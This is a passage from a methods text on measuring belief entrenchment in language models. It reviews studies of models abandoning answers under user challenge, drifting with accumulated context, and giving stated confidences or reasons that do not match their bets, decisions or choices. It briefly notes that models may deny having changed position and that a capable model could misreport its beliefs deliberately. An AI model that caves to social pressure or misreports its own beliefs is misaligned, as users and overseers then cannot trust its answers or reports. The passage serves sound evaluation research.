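None of the challenges contained evidence. Gemma looks much firmer than Mistral when the user asks it to reconsider, but slightly less firm when the user asks whether it is sure. We therefore cannot tell from a single phrase which of two models holds its answers more firmly.

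Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found an even larger difference. On questions about causal judgement, Mistral Large 2 kept 13 per cent of its answers when the user asked it to think again carefully. It kept 98 per cent when the user first asked for a confidence score and then explained that all models get the request to think again. The second prompt changed two things, so the effect could come from the reassuring explanation or from the model having just reported high confidence. The models date from 2024.

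The experimenter can check for compliance in a retraction query by asking "Is p true?" in half the runs and "Is p false?" in the other half. A compliant model will tend to say yes to both. A stronger check adds a hint, such as a fact-checker who "had doubts about the first statement", and reverses it in another set of runs. If the model gives up whichever statement the hint casts doubt on, its choice is too sensitive to social cues for the neutral runs to be good evidence of which belief it holds more firmly. If it keeps the same statement even when the hint casts doubt on it, the comparison is more credible than one from neutral runs alone.

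### Earlier turns

Text already in the conversation can change a model's later answers, even if nobody intended it to. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool or action implied a position. In the persuasion test, another model argued with them for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and whether to answer unsafe requests. In the reading test, models read political and philosophical texts of up to 80,000 words and answered survey questions about politics.

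| Model | Persuasion: stated position changed | Persuasion: behaviour changed | Reading: stated position changed | Reading: behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% | 38% | 18% | 18% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 19% | 7% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 9% |

Stated positions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. An experimenter who relied on stated positions could conclude too early that a model had stopped changing. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that a model may deny having changed its position while acting differently. The summary describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the texts, but in the study the model only had them in its context.

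A change of view after reading an argument can be reasonable, so Geng and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to relevant content. For each survey topic, they masked the sentences closest to it in meaning. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers even with the 200 closest sentences masked, about as many as with the full text. This suggests that the overall character of the text matters more than its content on the topic. The test is not conclusive, because a relevant argument can be worded quite differently from the survey question and so go unmasked.

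These were contested moral and political questions, and beliefs about copper or Canberra may well be more stable. Still, if unrelated text can shift an answer, so can the previous forty retraction queries. Answers would then drift over the session, with late answers differing from early ones. To detect this, the experimenter can put a few control pairs at both the beginning and the end, and randomise the order of the rest. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* offers a useful design for the controls, multiple-choice items on which every option is correct. If a model changes its choice after the context grows, its ability to solve the problem cannot explain the change.

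Fresh contexts prevent the problem, but an entrenchment ordering measured in them may not describe an assistant two hours into a conversation, just as an ordering measured under one assigned persona may not describe another. If the result has to apply to long conversations, the experimenter should repeat some of the queries at the end of typical long conversations.

### Variation between runs

Even with random sampling switched off, Pawitan and Holmes found that about 1 per cent of a model's answers differed between runs. A change of version is a larger source of variation. When asked to think again, GPT-4 changed 83 per cent of its answers to logic questions, while GPT-4o changed 18 per cent. If a provider updates a model midway through an experiment, the update could therefore produce a difference in firmness between the statements tested early and those tested late.

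More runs reduce sampling error but not errors that every run shares. Suppose a model keeps p over q in 70 per cent of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 20 runs | 20 | 22 points |
| 1 wording, 200 runs | 200 | 20 points |
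| 10 wordings, 20 runs each | 200 | 7 points |

Running the same prompt 200 times instead of 20 barely improves the estimate, while spreading the 200 runs over ten prompts reduces the error by two thirds. An experimenter who treats 200 runs of one prompt as independent evidence about the belief would calculate a standard error of about 3 points, which covers only the variation between runs of that prompt.

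### Whether stated confidence predicts what the model does

Pal and colleagues compared the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three kinds of behaviour, starting with how the models update. Using 767 real patient records, they showed a model some of a patient's measurements and read the probability of diabetes from its token probabilities. They then revealed the remaining measurements and read the probability again. To calculate what the second probability should have been, they also asked the model how likely those measurements would be in a patient with diabetes and in one without. For instance, a model that starts at 0.30 and considers the new measurements twice as likely with diabetes as without it should move to 0.46.

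The mean squared difference between the actual and the correct second probability was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points. The abstract gives the largest average difference as 30 per cent, but both figures can be right because squaring gives more weight to large gaps.

The gap combines errors in the second probability with errors in the model's estimates of how likely the measurements were, and those estimates are hard for anyone to make. The model also gave its second probability in the same conversation as its first, so it could see its earlier answer. However, for every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the real diagnosis less well than either the calculated probability or the one given before the new measurements. These models' estimates therefore contained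 useful information that was not reflected in their second probabilities.

The second comparison was between beliefs and bets. Pal and colleagues took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked for the probability of each event, and then offered a bet at the market's price. If a model's probability is higher than the price, it should bet on the event. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake this share:

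(probability − price) / (1 − price)

A model that states a probability of 0.55 and is offered a price of 0.45 should stake about 18 per cent. No model bet more than 79 per cent of the time on the side its stated probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Every model except Gemma chose the right side when betting on a fair coin, so incompetence at betting does not explain this.

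Learning the market price might reasonably make a model bet less, because the price is evidence, but a model that moves from 0.55 part of the way towards a price of 0.45 should still bet on "Yes". Two other explanations for the mismatched bets are harder to exclude. The first is measurement error, since a small error can change which side appears correct when the stated probability is close to the price. The second is the wording of the prompt. The published example of the betting prompt shows the calculation only for a bet on "Yes", while the coin prompt shows it for both sides. If all the betting prompts had this form, they may have pulled bets towards "Yes". Counting how many of the mismatched bets were on "Yes" would test this.

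The third comparison tested whether models defend their answers more often when they are more confident in them. A workshop paper, *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, calls a model "belief-consistent" if, on average, it does not defer more often when its confidence is higher. A model can meet this definition whether it defers often or rarely overall. Pal and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by confidence, then calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept when challenged. A correlation of 1 means that the share always rises with confidence.

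| Model | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | – |

These are averages over four datasets, and the separate results vary widely. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when confidence was measured from token probabilities and 0.64 when it was measured from repeated answers. Llama therefore gave up its most confident answers most readily under the first method but tended to keep them under the second. With only ten groups, a score between about −0.65 and 0.65 is compatible with no relation, so many of the moderate scores for single datasets are weak evidence of one. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect,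 so a share that rose steadily from 50 to 52 per cent across the ten groups would score 1.

### Whether one belief could explain both the report and the decision

The betting test assumes that the model wants to make money. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid such assumptions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Two conditions must hold if a roughly rational agent with the stated probability made those decisions:

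- Sufficiency: once we know the stated probability, the decision gives no further information about whether the patient is ill.
- Monotonicity: as the stated probability rises, decisions shift towards those that make more sense for an ill patient.

Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent probability of being ill, then diagnoses twenty of them as ill. If those twenty are ill more often than the other eighty, the diagnoses contained information that the stated probability left out.

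Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency. Nine were clearly monotone, six were compatible with weak monotonicity, and one, Llama on children with fever, violated it. To measure how large the failures of sufficiency were, the researchers predicted the diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and by 15 per cent for Llama. Llama's stated probabilities also changed much more than the other models' when the prompt mentioned how an evaluator would score them. For the other models, the change was about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

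A model can fail the sufficiency test even when its report and its decision come from the same belief. If it rounds 27 and 33 per cent to 30 when it reports but not when it decides, its decisions will contain information that its reports leave out. The same happens if its estimate varies slightly from one fresh context to the next. Passing both tests shows only that some rational agent with the reported beliefs would have behaved the same way, so a sufficiently capable model could still be misreporting deliberately.

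A model's probabilities can also agree with its decisions and still break the rules of probability. For example, a model might give a patient a 20 per cent chance of having a disease, but 10 per cent if the patient is under 50 and 40 per cent otherwise, with the two age groups equally likely. The figures for the two groups imply an overall chance of 25 per cent, not 20. Models made many such errors, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily make fewer.

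### Stated reasons and the factors that explain choices

Freedman and Toni asked language models to choose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Every choice involved a trade-off. They fitted a simple statistical model to the choices on 400 problems, and it correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on another 100, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute the language model named had the greatest weight in the prediction only 61.0 per cent of the time.

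Many of the mismatches occurred when two attributes had similar weight. In the quarter of cases where the weights were closest, the named attribute differed from the predicted one 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent where one attribute clearly dominated. To test which account was more accurate when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt and asked again. Removing the predicted attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of 314 cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36 per cent. The stated reason had some bearing on the choice, but the pattern of past choices was a better guide. When a model explains why it gave up one belief and kept another, the experimenter should therefore treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the prompt.

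### Two explanations for the gaps

Either the models have definite beliefs that current methods measure badly, or their beliefs have no ordering that stays the same across contexts.

Several results are consistent with poor measurement. Llama's apparent tendency to abandon confident answers on SimpleQA depended on how Pal and colleagues measured confidence, and they concede that better techniques might remove some of the inconsistencies. When Pawitan and Holmes asked for fair betting odds, GPT-4o gave even odds 55 per cent of the time, although it usually reported high confidence in its answers. It probably misinterpreted the question. Stability scores also depend on the choice of probe and estimator. The gaps in Yamin and colleagues' tests were small for the strongest models, as one would expect if those models had definite beliefs but reported them imprecisely.

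Other results are harder to attribute to measurement error. In Pal and colleagues' betting test, the direction of a model's bets under one goal correlated 85 to 90 per cent with their direction under another, so the bets were stable even though they disagreed with the model's stated probabilities. Random error would not produce two stable patterns that conflict. Freedman and Toni found that choices agreed only 73 per cent of the time when the same problem was rearranged and repeated, and they describe the underlying priorities as "probabilistic and local" rather than fixed.

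An experimenter could compare the two explanations by eliciting an ordering of the same ten statements in several contexts irrelevant to them, such as different wordings or an earlier conversation about cooking. Splitting the runs in each context in half gives two orderings per context. Kendall's τ then measures how well the orderings agree within a context and between contexts.

| τ within contexts | τ between contexts | Interpretation |
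|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | One ordering, with little noise |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | A different stable ordering in each context |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Too much noise to tell |

The middle result would favour the view that there is no context-independent ordering, but it would not prove it, because each context might add its own bias to one underlying ordering. If so, a simple correction, such as a single position effect for each context, should make the orderings agree, even on pairs that the experimenter did not use to estimate the correction. If every pair needs its own correction, the supposed underlying ordering explains nothing. Someone who blames the method should therefore state beforehand which better method would make the orderings agree.

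An entrenchment ordering that holds in only one context can still be useful. If a company always runs a model with the same system prompt and the same kind of question, an ordering measured in that set-up may predict which corrections will last there.

### An audit of a reversed result

Suppose an experimenter reports, in this invented example, that a model holds "Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world" more firmly than "Haydn taught Beethoven". In 20 retraction queries, the model kept only the Baikal statement 16 times and only the Haydn statement twice. An outcome decides a pair if it occurs in at least 15 runs, so this result counts as decisive. But the Baikal statement came first every time, in both the news and the questions. An auditor therefore reverses both orders and runs the query another 20 times.

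| Order in news and questions | Only Baikal kept | Only Haydn kept | Neither kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baikal first | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Haydn first | 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 |

By the same rule, the second row shows that the Haydn statement is more entrenched. If order made no difference, a contrast this large would occur about 3 times in 100,000. On the log-odds scale, the Baikal statement leads by 2.08 when it comes first and trails by 1.61 when it comes second. Its lead from content is half the sum of 2.08 and −1.61, or 0.23. The effect of position is half their difference, or 1.84. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.5, so the data show a strong effect of position and no clear difference between the beliefs.

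The model gave up both statements in only 2 of 40 runs, so pooling the rows to get 19 against 17 and reporting a tie would be wrong.

The auditor still doesn't know which order matters, that of the news or that of the questions, and runs the two missing combinations.

| First in the news | First in the questions | Only Baikal kept | Only Haydn kept | Neither kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
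| Baikal | Baikal | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Haydn | Haydn | 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Baikal | Haydn | 4 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Haydn | Baikal | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In 72 of the 80 runs, the model kept exactly one statement. That statement came first in the questions 60 times, but first in the news 38 times, close to half. So which statement the model kept depended on the order of the questions.

The answers to the first question suggest why. The model affirmed the Baikal statement in 33 of 40 runs when the auditor asked about it first, counting runs in which it kept both, and the Haydn statement in 31 of 40 when that came first. A model that had taken in the news could not confidently believe both statements. The model seems to have answered the first question as if it had heard no news, and then rejected the other statement to stay consistent with its own answer.

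The experiment therefore provides no comparison between the two beliefs. If the experimenter listed every pair in a fixed order, the whole reported ordering is in doubt, even if it contains no cyclic triples, and every pair needs retesting with the questions in reverse order. A better query would ask for a single choice among "only the first is true", "only the second is true", "both are false" and "impossible to tell", with the statements and the options in a new order each time. The model would then have to apply the new information before committing to either statement.

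### What a report of the measurement should state

- The exact model version, the dates of the test, the system prompt, the sampling temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed.
- What the score measures: confidence, resistance to a challenge, stability or choices in retraction queries.
- Every statement tested, with its screening result, the cut-off and the number of statements excluded.
- The full text of each query, including all wordings and any instruction to treat the material as fictional.
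- Everything in the context before each question, including the model's own earlier answers.
- The counts for each pair, separately for each order of the news and of the questions.
- The number of refusals, runs in which the model kept both statements, and unreadable answers.
- The number of different prompts as well as the number of runs, and how well the results agree between prompts.
- The results for control pairs, at both the beginning and the end of the session.
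- The results of the consistency tests, next to the scores that random answers would get.
- For scores based on activations, the probe and the estimator.
- Any behaviour that the ordering predicted and that the experimenter had not used to construct it.
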